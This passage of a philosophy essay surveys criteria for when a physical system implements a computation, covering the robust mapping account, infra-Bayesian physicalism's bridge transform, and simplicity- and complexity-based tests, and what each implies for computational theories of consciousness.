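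We could make the gate pass by treating "below one volt" as a single physical state. The physical states would correspond one-to-one with the computational states, so neither could reveal more than the other. But we could also treat "at T or T+2" as a single physical state, and the rock would pass as the alternating machine. Anderson and Piccinini mean the condition to determine which microphysical states we may group together, so we can't choose the groups first and then apply it. Nor can we use the complete state of every atom in the gate, because the heat from earlier steps would reveal much of the gate's history.

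They do allow us to leave out parts that support the computation without encoding its variables, such as a computer's fan. If a computer saves a log of everything it does, we can presumably ignore the log too and look only at the voltages in its registers. The AND gate is harder because the same voltage carries both the output and the unwanted record. Milkowski considers whether someone could defeat the account by contriving which states count as irrelevant. He thinks this looks unpromising because excluding states could upset the match in information. But grouping T with T+2 removes the mismatch.

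One possible rule treats two physical states as one if no part of the system responds differently to them. This would let the AND gate pass but still exclude the rock, whose next temperature depends on whether it is now at T or T+2. However, the rule is about causes, so we would already have to know a good deal about the system's causal structure to apply the predictive criterion.

The third condition also doesn't specify which inputs to include or how likely to make each one, so we have to choose, as with any predictive test. If both of the AND gate's inputs are always 1, we learn nothing new about them from its output voltage, and the gate passes. It fails only if we include inputs of 0, which it may never receive.

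### Do brains pass?

In *The case against medium independence*, Chirimuuta (2024) doubts that brains have the kind of states the account needs. A computation is medium-independent if different materials could implement it. Chirimuuta argues that this requires a sharp line between the physical properties that carry a code and those that don't. Engineers design digital computers to keep the two separate, which takes a lot of energy. The computers need fans, for instance, to stop heat from disturbing the voltages. Brains evolved under pressure to save energy, so Chirimuuta expects them to use whatever physical properties their cells happen to have.

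She compares two ways of sending messages with a flock of sheep. The first uses electric fences so that the sheep can stand only in positions the code allows. Any objects that could take up those positions would work just as well. The second lets the sheep roam and gradually develops a code that fits their movements. This takes fewer resources and conveys more, but the weather, the terrain and the sheep's hunger all affect the message. What matters to the code can't be separated from what doesn't, and replacing the sheep with goats would change what is conveyed.

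Anderson and Piccinini reply that although every implementation depends on its medium, it doesn't follow that the computation does. They point out that different mechanisms could produce the rate and timing of a neuron's spikes. In their view, the robust mapping account can accommodate any number of irrelevant physical properties, however mixed they are with the relevant ones. They agree that brains aren't like digital computers and that a sparse description would miss much of what brains compute.

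This answers the argument about materials, but brains could still fail the third condition. Suppose we describe a neuron as either firing or silent. A neuron that has fired often in the last second may have less transmitter left, so its next spike will affect other neurons less. We could then learn more about the computation's past and future from the neuron's chemistry than from knowing only that it is firing. We could add the amount of transmitter to the computational state, but other details might matter too, and we would have to keep adding variables until the description included everything relevant.

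This is a serious difficulty for computational sufficiency. If the third condition excludes brains, it excludes the one case of consciousness that everybody grants. If brains pass only under an extremely detailed description, then perhaps very little besides a brain could implement the same computation. Anderson and Piccinini argue that cognition involves computation in their robust sense, so they expect brains to pass, but they add that finding the physical signature of that computation in neural systems will take empirical work.

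### Other objections

Danielle Williams objects on The Brains Blog that the book uses two accounts of computation despite promising one. It applies the robust mapping account to artifacts, but for brains it relies on Piccinini's earlier mechanistic account, on which a computer is a mechanism with the function of computing. She doubts that the mechanistic account explains implementation at all. Omitting physical details from a description of a mechanism only makes the description simpler, and she doesn't see how this could lead to a formally defined automaton.

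Anderson and Piccinini reply that the accounts are complementary. The robust mapping account determines whether a system implements a computation, whether or not that is the system's function. The mechanistic account applies to systems that also have the function of performing it. They think that omitting the right details can leave a description that matches the mathematical definition of an automaton. The payroll computer presumably doesn't have the function of running C. If that function were necessary, we could stop looking for a hidden C, but the robust mapping account doesn't require it.

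Milkowski suspects that the book's emphasis on medium independence is redundant, since we can also describe a chemical reaction in terms of its degrees of freedom. Anderson and Piccinini answer that they claim medium independence only for computations, which are methods for solving mathematical problems.

Curtis-Trudel objects to the search for a universal criterion. In *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism?*, he treats physical-computational equivalence as one proposal among several for using computational ideas in science, and supports this by comparing computing to counting. Anderson and Piccinini respond that different counts of the same objects are all objective, because each depends on a particular way of dividing them. For example, a thousand cat statues arranged in the shape of a cat are both one statue and a thousand. They accept that we can also divide a physical system's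 states in many ways, but argue that only some of these divisions reflect its structure and dynamics well enough to count as computing.

Kersten considers the book a clear success but wonders whether the new account makes the mechanistic one obsolete. He also notes that the book says little about how neuroscientists and cognitive scientists use computational models, an omission for which some critics have faulted other accounts of implementation. The omission matters here because the brain is where the third condition is hardest to apply.

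### What Anderson and Piccinini say about consciousness

Anderson and Piccinini believe that causal powers can account for computational properties, but not for the physical qualities that consciousness most likely involves. Kersten quotes them as arguing that if experience were only structure and causal powers, there would be no experience, but we do have experiences. Kersten thinks this dismisses illusionists, who hold that experience isn't what it seems to be, too quickly. An illusionist can deny that consciousness has special qualities without denying that it exists.

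If Anderson and Piccinini are right, a computer simulation of a brain would leave out its conscious aspects, and robustly implementing C would not be enough to make the payroll computer conscious. But their three conditions don't depend on this view, so someone who accepts computational sufficiency could adopt them and reject the argument about qualities. Anderson and Piccinini also allow a system to implement several computations robustly, because a physical property that is irrelevant to one may be relevant to another. The payroll computer could therefore robustly implement both the payroll computation and C.

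## Asking whether the physical world depends on a program's output

Unlike most of the criteria so far, infra-Bayesian physicalism doesn't need someone to propose a mapping first. On this theory, roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical world would be different had the program's output been different. A working calculator shows 63 when you enter 7 × 9, and it would show 64 if 7 × 9 were 64. A house numbered 63 would have the same number whatever 7 × 9 was.

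Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published the theory in 2021 to describe an idealized agent that treats itself as an ordinary part of the world. The agent knows its own program, and it finds its place in the world by working out on which inputs the universe is running that program. This requires a formal test for which programs the universe runs. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explained to Filan that the test compares how the world would look under each possible output of a program. If the world would look the same, we can't be sure that the program is running. If it would look completely different, we can be sure. If the two pictures partly overlap, the size of the overlap determines a probability.

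### Beliefs about programs and the world

The product of 7 and 9 is 63 and couldn't have been 64, but someone who hasn't worked it out can consider both answers. The theory therefore starts from the beliefs of someone who is uncertain what programs output.

We begin with a finite list of programs, each with a fixed input. An assignment gives every program on the list an output. If each program outputs 0 or 1, a list of one program has two possible assignments, and a list of three has eight. Kosoy and Appel write Γ for the set of all assignments. Some programs never stop and so have no output, but an assignment gives them one anyway. Kosoy considers this harmless because nobody could observe anything that contradicts the assigned output.

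The second ingredient is a set Φ of possible states of the physical world, where a state can be a whole history. A hypothesis, written Θ, is a joint belief about Γ and Φ, and each hypothesis can describe the world in its own terms, such as atoms or tennis balls. The belief has to cover both Γ and Φ because they may be linked. For example, you might not know what 7 × 9 is or what a calculator will show, but still know that the two will match.

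Ordinary probability theory represents a belief as a single probability distribution, while infra-Bayesian theory uses a set of them. One distribution is enough for a coin you know is fair, but if someone has bent the coin and you have no idea how, your belief might be the set of all distributions over heads and tails. Kosoy calls this kind of ignorance Knightian uncertainty. The theory also allows the probabilities in a distribution to add up to less than 1. If a set contains a distribution, it also contains every distribution with lower probabilities.

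### The bridge transform

The bridge transform takes a hypothesis and adds a third item, a set α of assignments that the physical world leaves open. For a program that outputs 0 or 1, α = {0, 1} means nothing in the world reveals the output, so the program isn't running. If α = {0}, the world reveals that the output is 0, so the program is running.

We can't choose α freely. If the world leaves two assignments open, replacing one with the other while keeping the physical state fixed should give a combination that the hypothesis allows. If the hypothesis excludes that combination, the world depends on the output and α is too large.

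In symbols, let θ give a probability to each triple (y, α, x), where y is an assignment, α is a set of assignments and x is a physical state. Then θ belongs to the bridge transform of Θ, written Br(Θ), if and only if:

1. θ gives positive probability only to triples in which y is a member of α; and

2. for every function s from Γ to Γ, the distribution θₛ belongs to Θ, where

θₛ(y′, x) = Σ θ(y, α, x), summed over all y and α such that s(y) = y′ and y′ ∈ α.

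The function s is a rule for replacing assignments. The sum leaves out any case in which the replacement falls outside α, because the world rules out that assignment. The probabilities may therefore add up to less than 1.

### One program and one bit

Suppose there is one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and the whole physical world is a single bit. You have no idea what the program outputs.

In the first hypothesis, the bit always equals the output. If both are 0, α = {0, 1} fails because replacing the output with 1 gives output 1 and bit 0, which the hypothesis rules out. Only α = {0} passes. Likewise, if both are 1, only α = {1} passes. The program is therefore certainly running in either case.

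In the second hypothesis, the bit is a fair coin toss unrelated to the program. Here α = {0, 1} passes, because the bit is still a fair coin toss after any replacement. The program may therefore not be running. But if the output is 0, α = {0} also passes. The sum omits any replacement that changes the output to 1, since it falls outside α, so there is nothing to test. The transform can therefore establish that a program is running, but not that it isn't.

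The bit can also depend only partly on the program's output. Suppose the bit matches the output 90 percent of the time. We can describe this as the bit copying the output 80 percent of the time and being a fair coin toss the other 20 percent, since half of those tosses match by luck. Kosoy and Appel prove that the greatest possible probability that the program isn't running equals the overlap between the two distributions for the bit, which is 20 percent here.

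| Hypothesis | Chance that the bit is 1 if the output is 0 | Chance that the bit is 1 if the output is 1 | Lowest probability that the program is running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit equals output | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Bit usually equals output | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| Bit is an independent coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0% |

### Why ordinary probabilities fail

These results depend on your having no probability for the program's output. Suppose instead that you think 0 and 1 are equally likely, and that the bit is still an independent coin toss. Then α = {0, 1} fails, although we would expect it to pass as before. One of the replacement rules turns every output into 0, so applying it would make 0 certain, but your belief gives 0 only a 50 percent chance. If the probabilities have to add up to 1, the only way to pass is to treat the program as running in every case, even though the bit has nothing to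 do with the program.

Certainty has the same effect. If you know that 2 + 2 is 4, your hypothesis excludes every other answer, so no physical state is compatible with another answer. Even an empty box then counts as computing 2 + 2. Kosoy accepts that with ordinary probabilities the transform treats more or less all programs as always running, and concludes that we can meaningfully ask whether the universe is running a program only if we have Knightian uncertainty about its output.

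This makes the answer depend on who is asking. A student who doesn't know whether a number is prime can ask whether a particular laptop is testing it, but a mathematician who already knows can't. Kosoy and Appel raise this problem and suggest that once an agent has learned a fact, the fact really is present in the physical world, because the agent is part of that world. This may be true of the universe as a whole, but it doesn't explain why the mathematician's knowledge should affect what an empty box computes. If a computation C is sufficient for consciousness, someone who knew all of C's outputs would have to count every rock as running it.

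We could avoid this by stipulating complete uncertainty about the outputs, whatever anyone knows. But then we need facts about how the world would differ if a piece of mathematics were different, and the laws of physics don't obviously supply them.

### A rock, a computer and a slip of paper

Suppose you haven't worked out whether 8,633 is prime. If a computer runs a program that tests this and shows the result, the screen matches the program's output, as in the first hypothesis above.

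A rock in the sun warms up the same way whether or not 8,633 is prime, so the transform gives no reason to think that the rock is running the program. Putnam's mapping doesn't help, because relabeling the rock's temperatures doesn't make them depend on the output. But the rock's temperature at noon does equal the output of a program that calculates it from the laws of heat and the conditions at dawn. If you know those laws but haven't done the calculation, the rock counts under the transform as running a simulation of itself, which seems harmless. By the same reasoning, a brain runs an exact simulation of itself, however messy its chemistry, so brains qualify more easily under the transform than under the robust mapping account.

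We could make the rock test primes by describing it in a strange way. Suppose the rock is certain to be warm at noon. We define a quantity that is 1 if the rock is warm and 8,633 is prime, or if the rock is cold and 8,633 isn't prime, and 0 otherwise. At noon this quantity equals the program's output. The transform allows this description because each hypothesis can use its own terms. Kosoy would start with a preference for simple hypotheses, and building a fact about primes into the definition of a temperature is not simple. But then the preference for simplicity excludes the rock, not the transform.

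Stored answers are a harder case. Suppose a computer tested whether 8,633 is prime, and its owner wrote "not prime" on a slip of paper and scrapped the computer the same day. If we describe only the slip, the writing depends on the program's output just as the screen did. The transform therefore counts the program as running, although the slip isn't doing any division. If a child had written "not prime" as a guess, the slip would look the same, but the child would have written it whatever the answer was, so the transform wouldn't require the program to be running.

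Kosoy and Appel can reply that a physical state may be a whole history. This history includes yesterday's test, so the universe did run the program at some time, and the slip is good evidence of that. The reply is sensible for a theory about the universe as a whole, but it is less useful for finding out whether the slip, or the payroll computer, is running a program now.

The theory also doesn't count copies. Kosoy told Filan that the number of copies of a program isn't well defined. Two servers in different rooms may seem to be two copies, but it is much less clear whether one machine that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors counts as two. If someone's brain is running C, then the universe is running C, whatever the payroll computer does. To ask about the computer alone, we would have to limit Φ to its states, which makes the theory vulnerable to stored answers.

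### Depending on an output without carrying out the process

The slip of paper suggests that a physical object can depend on a program's output without going through the program's steps. *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, a blog post by julianrdcosta, describes two devices for multiplying single digits. One stores all 100 products in memory and looks up the answer. The other has a circuit that works out the answer by shifting and adding. If someone filled the memory by doing the multiplications, both displays depend on what 7 × 8 is. The transform treats the two devices alike even though only the circuit multiplies.

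Even the arrangement of chocolates in a box can depend on the result of a multiplication. Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, lists what would have to be true if the universe never ran the computation 7 × 9: nobody could enter it on a working calculator, work it out mentally, or arrange 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid.

The transform also can't distinguish between two methods that we know give the same answer. Suppose one program adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, and another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. If our hypothesis includes the theorem that they agree, a computer that runs the second program also determines the output of the first, so it counts as running both.

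This matters for computational sufficiency, which is usually a claim about a process. If depending on the final output were enough, functionalism would again come close to behaviorism.

A defender of the theory can also ask, for each step of C, about a program that outputs C's complete state at that step. A slip with only C's final answer usually won't settle these outputs, but a computer that runs C will. Kosoy and Appel use a similar idea for an agent's memories. They treat a history as real only if the universe has also run the agent on every earlier part of that history and the agent would have taken the actions it remembers.

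This brings the test much closer to the process, but a printed log of every step would still pass, because the log depends on all the outputs. To exclude such recordings, we would need a causal condition like Chalmers's.

Ogren is willing to tie experience directly to the facts that the physical world determines. If the world determines exactly how a complete model of your brain would respond to a certain kiss in a thunderstorm, then on this view you have had that kiss. Rough knowledge isn't enough, because you can predict that you'd dislike getting wet without anyone running the full computation. Perhaps simulating a brain is the only way to learn its exact response, in which case exact dependence would be reliable evidence that the computation had occurred. But this assumes that the computation has no shortcut, and the bridge transform doesn't supply that assumption.

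### Programs that the original transform can't rule out

In the coin toss example, the transform allowed for the possibility that the program was running, even though the bit had nothing to do with it. Kosoy and Appel allowed this because any description of the world might leave out finer details, and those details might depend on further programs. Kosoy told Filan that there could be something smaller than quantum fields that encodes many suffering humans.

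This restricts what an agent can want in an odd way. Infra-Bayesian agents judge a plan by the worst case their beliefs allow. If an agent wants a program not to run, the worst case is always that the program runs, and no plan can improve on that. The agent therefore acts as though running more programs were never worse, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. For example, if an agent cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and being in a green room, it has to rank having both at least as high as having either alone, and rank having neither at the bottom, even if the green room is a torture chamber.

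Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that people don't seem to have such preferences, since we can imagine worlds that would be worse than nothing. A selfish agent with these preferences would have to rank death as its worst outcome, and another copy of itself could never make things worse. They consider several responses, including that the formalism is wrong and that we should accept the consequences. The original transform has a related weakness as a criterion for implementation, because it can't rule out that the rock is running C, even though it doesn't imply that it is.

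The same problem affects the application to quantum mechanics. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* models an agent that observes a quantum system and records the results on a memory tape. The hypothesis uses a formula called the Born rule to give each possible measurement its usual probabilities, but it doesn't constrain the correlations between measurements. Because the transform can't rule programs out, the highest probability that the universe runs the agent with any given record is 1. The paper therefore calculates the highest probability that the universe doesn't run the agent with that record.

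These probabilities don't exactly match the Copenhagen interpretation, in which each observation leaves only one outcome, because versions of the agent with different records can both be running. The paper therefore treats the result as a form of the many-worlds interpretation. However, it proves a looser agreement. The highest probability that no version of the agent has any record from a given set is close to 1 if the Born rule makes that set very unlikely, and close to 0 if the rule makes it very likely. The paper also expresses some doubt about the definition of the transform, because allowing every possible replacement rule seems unnatural when an assignment is really a list of outputs for separate programs.

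### Ogren's revision

Ogren presents a revised transform, based on Kosoy's mathematics, that can conclude that a program isn't running. It keeps only the results in which α is as large as the hypothesis permits, then adds whatever is needed to make these a consistent belief. If the bit always equals the output, the result is the same as before, because α could contain only one assignment. If the bit is an independent coin toss, only α = {0, 1} remains, so the program isn't running. Under this transform, an agent can prefer that a program not run, and the monotonicity principle no longer applies.

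Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change in 2021 but worried about its drawback. Learning more can only narrow down the possible answers under the original transform, but it can add a previously excluded answer under the revised one. Suppose the physical world has only one possible state and you know nothing about a program's output. The revised transform then implies that the program isn't running. If you later learn that the output is 0, the program counts as running, although nothing physical could have changed.

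Ogren also notes that nobody has yet proved that agents of this kind can learn reliably, or that one particular transform is the only one with the properties we should want.

Another difficulty with a search like the one in the payroll computer is that the result can depend on how finely we describe the system. If we describe the computer only by the salaries it prints, and these don't depend on C's outputs, the revised transform rules C out. If we describe the voltage of every transistor, the transform might show that C is running.

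## Requiring the mapping to be simple or cheap to compute

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a preference for simple hypotheses kept a warm rock from counting as testing whether 8,633 is prime. Some writers build a similar preference into the definition of implementation. They argue that in a spurious implementation, the mapping does the computing and the rock contributes almost nothing. A mapping that is simple enough, or takes little enough computation to apply, couldn't do the computing itself.

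### A table that grows with the run

Suppose a machine's state consists of 100 bits, and we want a warming rock to implement 1,000 steps of its run. We can write a table that gives the machine's state for each of 1,000 temperatures, which takes 100,000 bits. A run of a million steps would need 100 million bits, and we would have to work out every new entry by running the machine elsewhere.

For a real computer with 100 wires, the mapping is much shorter because one rule for reading voltages as 0 or 1 covers every wire, whether the computer runs for ten steps or a billion.

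In the comments on steven0461's post *Taking Occam Seriously* (2009), SilasBarta proposed using this difference as a test. An interpretation of random motion has to keep expanding as the run continues, but the screen and keyboard we use to interpret a PC stay the same. Paul Almond, a former programmer whose essays the post recommended, replied that this may not matter for a computation that lasts ten seconds, because one fixed interpretation covers it.

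Another problem, which neither of them raised, is that if the machine follows a rule, we can replace the table with the rule, the starting state and an instruction to apply the rule once for each temperature. That mapping is the same length for a million steps as for a thousand. A criterion based on length therefore has to consider the shortest possible mapping, which may not be a table.

### How long is the shortest mapping?

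The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops, when run on some fixed universal computer (one that can run any program). A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a short program can print it, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* gives the example of the Mandelbrot set, a shape that shows new detail however far one zooms in but has very low complexity because a simple rule generates all of it.

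Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, ranks rival interpretations of a physical system by their Kolmogorov complexity and counts the simplest as the best. An interpretation consists of two functions. One maps the system's physical states to the states of an abstract machine, and the other maps the machine's inputs to things we can do to the system, such as pressing a key. As on Chalmers's account, the interpretation must also get the counterfactuals right.

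In *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* (2018), Millhouse explains that implementation comes in degrees on this view, and that we should judge an interpretation's length relative to K(M), the length of the shortest program for the machine M. An interpretation of 2,000 bits could contain all of M if K(M) is 2,000 bits, but not if K(M) is a million bits, in which case the physical system must supply the rest. Chalmers's zero machine with an input memory does badly by this standard, since a mapping from its stored inputs to the steps of a prime test presumably has to include the prime-testing program.

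The criterion also handles virtual memory, which was a problem for Chalmers's rule about separate regions. David Joslin argued that features of this kind make the mapping for an ordinary computer very complex. Millhouse thinks Joslin overstates the complexity. The instruction "follow the pointer, then read the cell" is short, and it stays the same however often the computer moves a stored number. Joslin also describes a harmless virus that calculates a few digits of π on one computer, then carries them to the next and continues. Millhouse expects each stop to count as a real part of the calculation under the simplicity criterion.

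No program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. We can show that a system has a short interpretation by producing one, but we usually can't show that no shorter one exists. We also can't find a hidden computation by trying every short mapping, because there are about 2 × 10^90 programs of just 300 bits.

### A waterfall that plays chess

We could limit how much computation the mapping requires, instead of its length. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains this approach with a waterfall. Suppose we choose n possible initial states of the water. If the laws of physics are reversible, each leads to a different final state. We can then number the initial and final states so that the waterfall carries out any reordering of the numbers 1 to n. To make it turn 1 into 3, for example, we label some initial state "1" and the final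 state it leads to "3". If the numbers encode chess positions and moves, the waterfall seems to play chess.

Aaronson asks how anyone would use the waterfall to choose a chess move. They would need a reduction, an efficient procedure for solving one problem using a solution to another. The reduction would have to turn a chess position into an initial state of the water and read a good move off the final state. Aaronson thinks any such procedure would almost certainly solve the chess problem by itself, without the waterfall. He conjectures that for every chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good program that doesn't use one and needs similar time and memory. Nobody has proved this, but if it is true, the waterfall contributes nothing to the chess, whatever an observer thinks.

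Complexity theorists have to exclude empty reductions when they identify the hardest problems in the class P, which contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time (roughly, a reasonable time). If a problem counted as "hardest" whenever a polynomial-time procedure could reduce every other problem in P to it, every problem in P would qualify, because the procedure could directly solve the problem it was given. Theorists therefore allow only weaker procedures, such as those whose working memory grows with the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million bits, that means a small multiple of 20 bits. Aaronson concludes that a waterfall is equivalent to a chess program only if we can show this using a procedure too weak to solve either problem.

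An ordinary chess computer passes this test because reading voltages is far easier than playing chess. Brains have a better chance of passing it than they do under the robust mapping account. A neuron's chemistry may reveal a lot about its past, but this doesn't matter if we can easily read off the computational state.

Complexity theory, however, describes how the work grows as problems get larger, and a toothache is a single run of limited length. Aaronson considers a similar worry about chess on a normal board. Perfect play would take perhaps 10^60 steps, which is a fixed number, so the theory strictly doesn't classify it as hard. He answers that in practice such constants are seldom large enough to make the theory misleading. This is reasonable for chess programs, which have to deal with many positions, but a procedure that only has to reproduce a single run could store the result. To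 exclude such a procedure, we have to ask what the system would do with other inputs, and Maudlin's argument casts doubt on whether that matters to an experience.

### A short mapping that does all the work

A short program can take a very long time to run, so a mapping can meet a limit on description length but exceed a limit on the work needed to compute it. Wiles, in *Kolmogorov Complexity vs. Computational Irreducibility*, distinguishes the length of an object's shortest description from whether we can speed up a process.

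A machine could have a row of 100 cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbors. There are eight combinations of three values, so the whole rule fits in 8 bits. A recorder could store the starting row and count the steps. Its mapping would be "apply the rule to the stored row as many times as the counter shows".

This mapping is short and never grows. It is also correct for counterfactuals, since it would give the right sequence for any starting row. But the recorder never updates a cell, so to find the machine's state at step 1,000, we have to do the entire computation of 100,000 cell updates ourselves.

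| System | Length of the mapping | Work needed to read step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rock with a table | 100,000 bits | One lookup, after someone has filled in the table |
| Recorder | Short | 100,000 cell updates |
| Circuit that updates the cells | Short | 100 voltage readings |

A limit on the mapping's length excludes the table but allows the recorder, while a limit on the work of applying the mapping does the opposite. Aaronson's comparison excludes both, because anyone with the table or the rule could do just as well without the rock or the recorder. It allows the circuit, because using the circuit saves us nearly all the work.

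The problem is more serious for minds. Suppose we store a complete scan of a brain on a disk and put a clock beside it. The mapping "simulate the scanned brain for as long as the clock has been running" gives the brain's later states. This mapping needs only the general laws that neurons follow, so it is far shorter than a description of the brain, and a limit on length relative to the brain's complexity wouldn't exclude it. If a short mapping were enough for implementation, computational sufficiency would imply that the disk and clock have experiences as the clock runs, even though nobody has run the simulation. Anyone who accepts computational sufficiency therefore has good reason to limit how much computation the mapping requires, as well as its length.

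### Weighing a mind by how hard it is to find

Almond wanted to avoid any cut-off on the length of the procedure used to find a mind in a physical system. If a mind's program has 10^21 bits, he found it arbitrary to say that the mind exists when a 10^21-bit procedure can find it, but not when the procedure needs one more bit. We would also need some procedure to find your mind in your brain, and nobody concludes from this that your mind only partly exists.

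Almond proposed that all these minds exist, but that a mind has less "measure", or statistical weight, if finding it takes a longer procedure, because a smaller share of all possible procedures would find it. Suppose there are two simulations of you, one about to see a red ball and the other a blue ball, and the second is harder to find. If you don't know which you are, Almond thinks you should expect to see red. But the mind that is harder to find wouldn't feel any different.

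SilasBarta compared a mind that needs such a long procedure to a computer whose every answer the buyer has to check by hand. Almond agreed that he would want a refund, but said he would also want one if the checking procedure were one bit shorter than the computer's own program. This is a good argument against drawing a sharp line at that point, but it doesn't show that a useless computer is running the program to a small degree.

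Brian Tomasik, in *How to Interpret a Physical System as a Mind*, on his website Reducing Suffering, develops the idea into a way of assigning moral importance. If interpretation i makes a physical system p run the computation c(p, i), and V gives each computation's moral value, then

value of p = Σ V(c(p, i)) × w(i), summed over all interpretations i.

The weights w(i) add up to 1. One option is to make them proportional to 2^−K(i), so that an interpretation ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of its weight. Tomasik also considers giving more weight to interpretations that support the right counterfactuals.

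Simplicity can help settle what a system's signals mean. In Tomasik's example, an agent repeats an action after receiving the signals 0011, 0110 and 0111, but avoids it after receiving 1111, 1011 and 1000. In a common code for signed numbers, the first three are 3, 6 and 7, and the others are −1, −5 and −8. On this reading, the agent seeks rewards and avoids punishments. If we read all six as positive, we would need a more complicated explanation of why the agent avoids the action after the last three.

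Tomasik doubts that the weights favor the right computations, because the simplest interpretations describe trivial ones. For instance, any process implements a two-state machine if we call everything before noon the first state and everything after it the second. Such computations are everywhere, so they might outweigh human beings unless V gives them almost no value. He also tries treating the computation as a hypothesis that explains the physical data, but fears that with enough data the best hypothesis would just be the laws of physics. He is unconvinced by Almond's suggestion that a single electron could implement any algorithm, because the usual definition requires a different physical state for each computational state.

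David Manheim applies the idea of a reduction to these examples in *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*. He points out that we could match each step of any machine's run to a whole number, so if Putnam's method worked, the list 1, 2, 3, ... would implement every machine. But someone has to run the machine to make the matches. Manheim argues that for a real implementation, we can give a mapping that is simple compared with the machine. He adds that mapping every machine would require solving the halting problem, the impossible task of determining for every program whether it will stop. This last argument goes too far, because critics of computational theories need to map only one mind, whose program we already know runs.

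One commenter objected that the mapping doesn't change the popcorn. If a brain can be conscious before anyone has mapped its states, the commenter argued, the popcorn shouldn't need a mapping either. Manheim replied, much as Copeland had about the wall, that the computing took place elsewhere. Another commenter thought Manheim had proposed a reasonable criterion but hadn't refuted anything, and Manheim conceded that "refuting" was perhaps too strong.

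### Does simplicity count against computational theories?

One can also turn the preference for short descriptions against computational theories of consciousness. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?*, a forum post based on a talk by a writer known as cube_flipper, uses Solomonoff induction (the SI of the title). This is an idealized method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced our observations and gives more weight to shorter ones. The argument has five premises:

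1. We should believe whatever Solomonoff induction would lead us to believe.
2. Our best model of the world contains a theory of physics, a "bridge" that reads experiences off a region of space and time, and a pointer to the region that is you.
3. A bridge based on computation is more complex than one based on a physical phenomenon, such as the electromagnetic field.
4. The physical bridge fits our experience at least as well.
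5. The best bridge is also the best theory of consciousness.

It follows that we should prefer a physical theory of consciousness. The case for the third premise is that computers have many layers. Electrical components make up logic gates, the gates run machine code, and the code runs programs in other languages. If the bridge has to describe how to interpret every layer, each layer makes it longer.

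The post replies that a simple general theory of implementation would cover all the layers at once, much as a law of gravity doesn't have to list the planets. But it concedes that there is no agreed theory of this kind, and that the right one might be simple to state but impossible to compute, which would make it infinitely complex under Solomonoff induction. Millhouse's criterion has this problem because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. We could avoid the problem by considering only mappings up to a certain length and running time. Searching through them all would take an extremely long time, but the search program could be short, and Solomonoff induction penalizes only program length.

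The third premise is therefore not secure, although a physical bridge might still be shorter because it starts directly from the physics. The fourth premise is hard to test. If we replaced someone's neurons with parts that did the same computation but produced a different electromagnetic field, the person would report no change, but someone who believes the physical theory could answer that the report was mistaken.

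### Which language should we measure in?

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Mathematicians usually set this aside because the lengths in any two universal languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. If that program is 5,000 bits long, switching languages can't offset the length of a 100-million-bit table. But the constant has no limit across all languages, and someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the rock's entire table. Even a modest constant matters if we weight minds by 2^−K, because a difference of 5,000 bits changes a mind's weight by a factor of 2^5000.

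Aaronson discusses a version of this problem that the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised in 1955. Something is "grue" if it is green before some date and blue afterwards, and "bleen" if it is the reverse. People who have only these two words need a long definition for "green". Aaronson replies that a bad vocabulary might make descriptions ten times longer, but needn't change how fast they grow as the problem gets larger. He admits that this doesn't explain why "green" suits the world better than "grue". In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett (2024) likewise treats simplicity as a property of form, whose connection with successful prediction depends on interpretation.

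Limiting how much computation the mapping can use still leaves the problem of choosing an encoding. For example, factoring takes no work if every number is given as a list of its prime factors. Aaronson assumes a reasonable encoding of the water's states, and argues that an encoding with chess solutions built in would no longer describe just a waterfall. That seems right, but like Mallah's rules, it relies on some physical descriptions being more natural than others.

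### Degrees of simplicity and the presence of pain

Simplicity comes in degrees, but it isn't clear that consciousness does. A pain can be weak or strong, but it seems either to exist or not. If we set a threshold for simplicity, one extra bit in a mapping could decide whether someone is suffering. Having no threshold also has odd consequences. Suppose two computers run the same conscious program, but the second has an irregular memory layout that takes ten more bits to describe. On Almond's view, with weights of 2^−K, the second mind has about a thousandth of the first one's measure. A torturer could then make his victim's suffering count for less by rearranging the memory, although the victim would notice no difference. Leuenberger (2021), in *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, also treats consciousness as varying in quantity, and argues that a realistic digital emulation of a brain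 would be orders of magnitude less conscious than the brain itself.

Tomasik accepts degrees because he doesn't think there is a further fact to get right. He compares attributing consciousness to a physical system with calling something a table. We could mentally carve a table out of any large block of matter, but we call something a table only when that is a natural way to see it. This view removes the problem about thresholds, but to accept it, people must believe that whether they have a headache depends on how best to describe them.

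For everyone else, it is puzzling that the length of a description should determine whether something is in pain. A brain doesn't contain its own mapping, and nobody has to write one for the pain to start. A defender can reply that the shortest possible length is a fact about the system (given a language), whether or not anyone writes the description, but it still seems like the wrong kind of fact to determine that. It might be better to treat simplicity as evidence that a system implements a computation. If a short, easily computed mapping fits the system over many different inputs, the best explanation is usually that the system's parts interact as the computation requires.

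Scientists use simplicity as evidence, though not all of them trust it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* quotes the biologist Francis Crick, who thought Occam's razor useful in physics but "a very dangerous implement in biology". Evolution often produces untidy mechanisms, so a brain's real computation may need a long mapping. If simplicity is only evidence of certain causal interactions, those interactions would be what makes the payroll computer implement C, and we would still need to specify them.

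## One system, several computations

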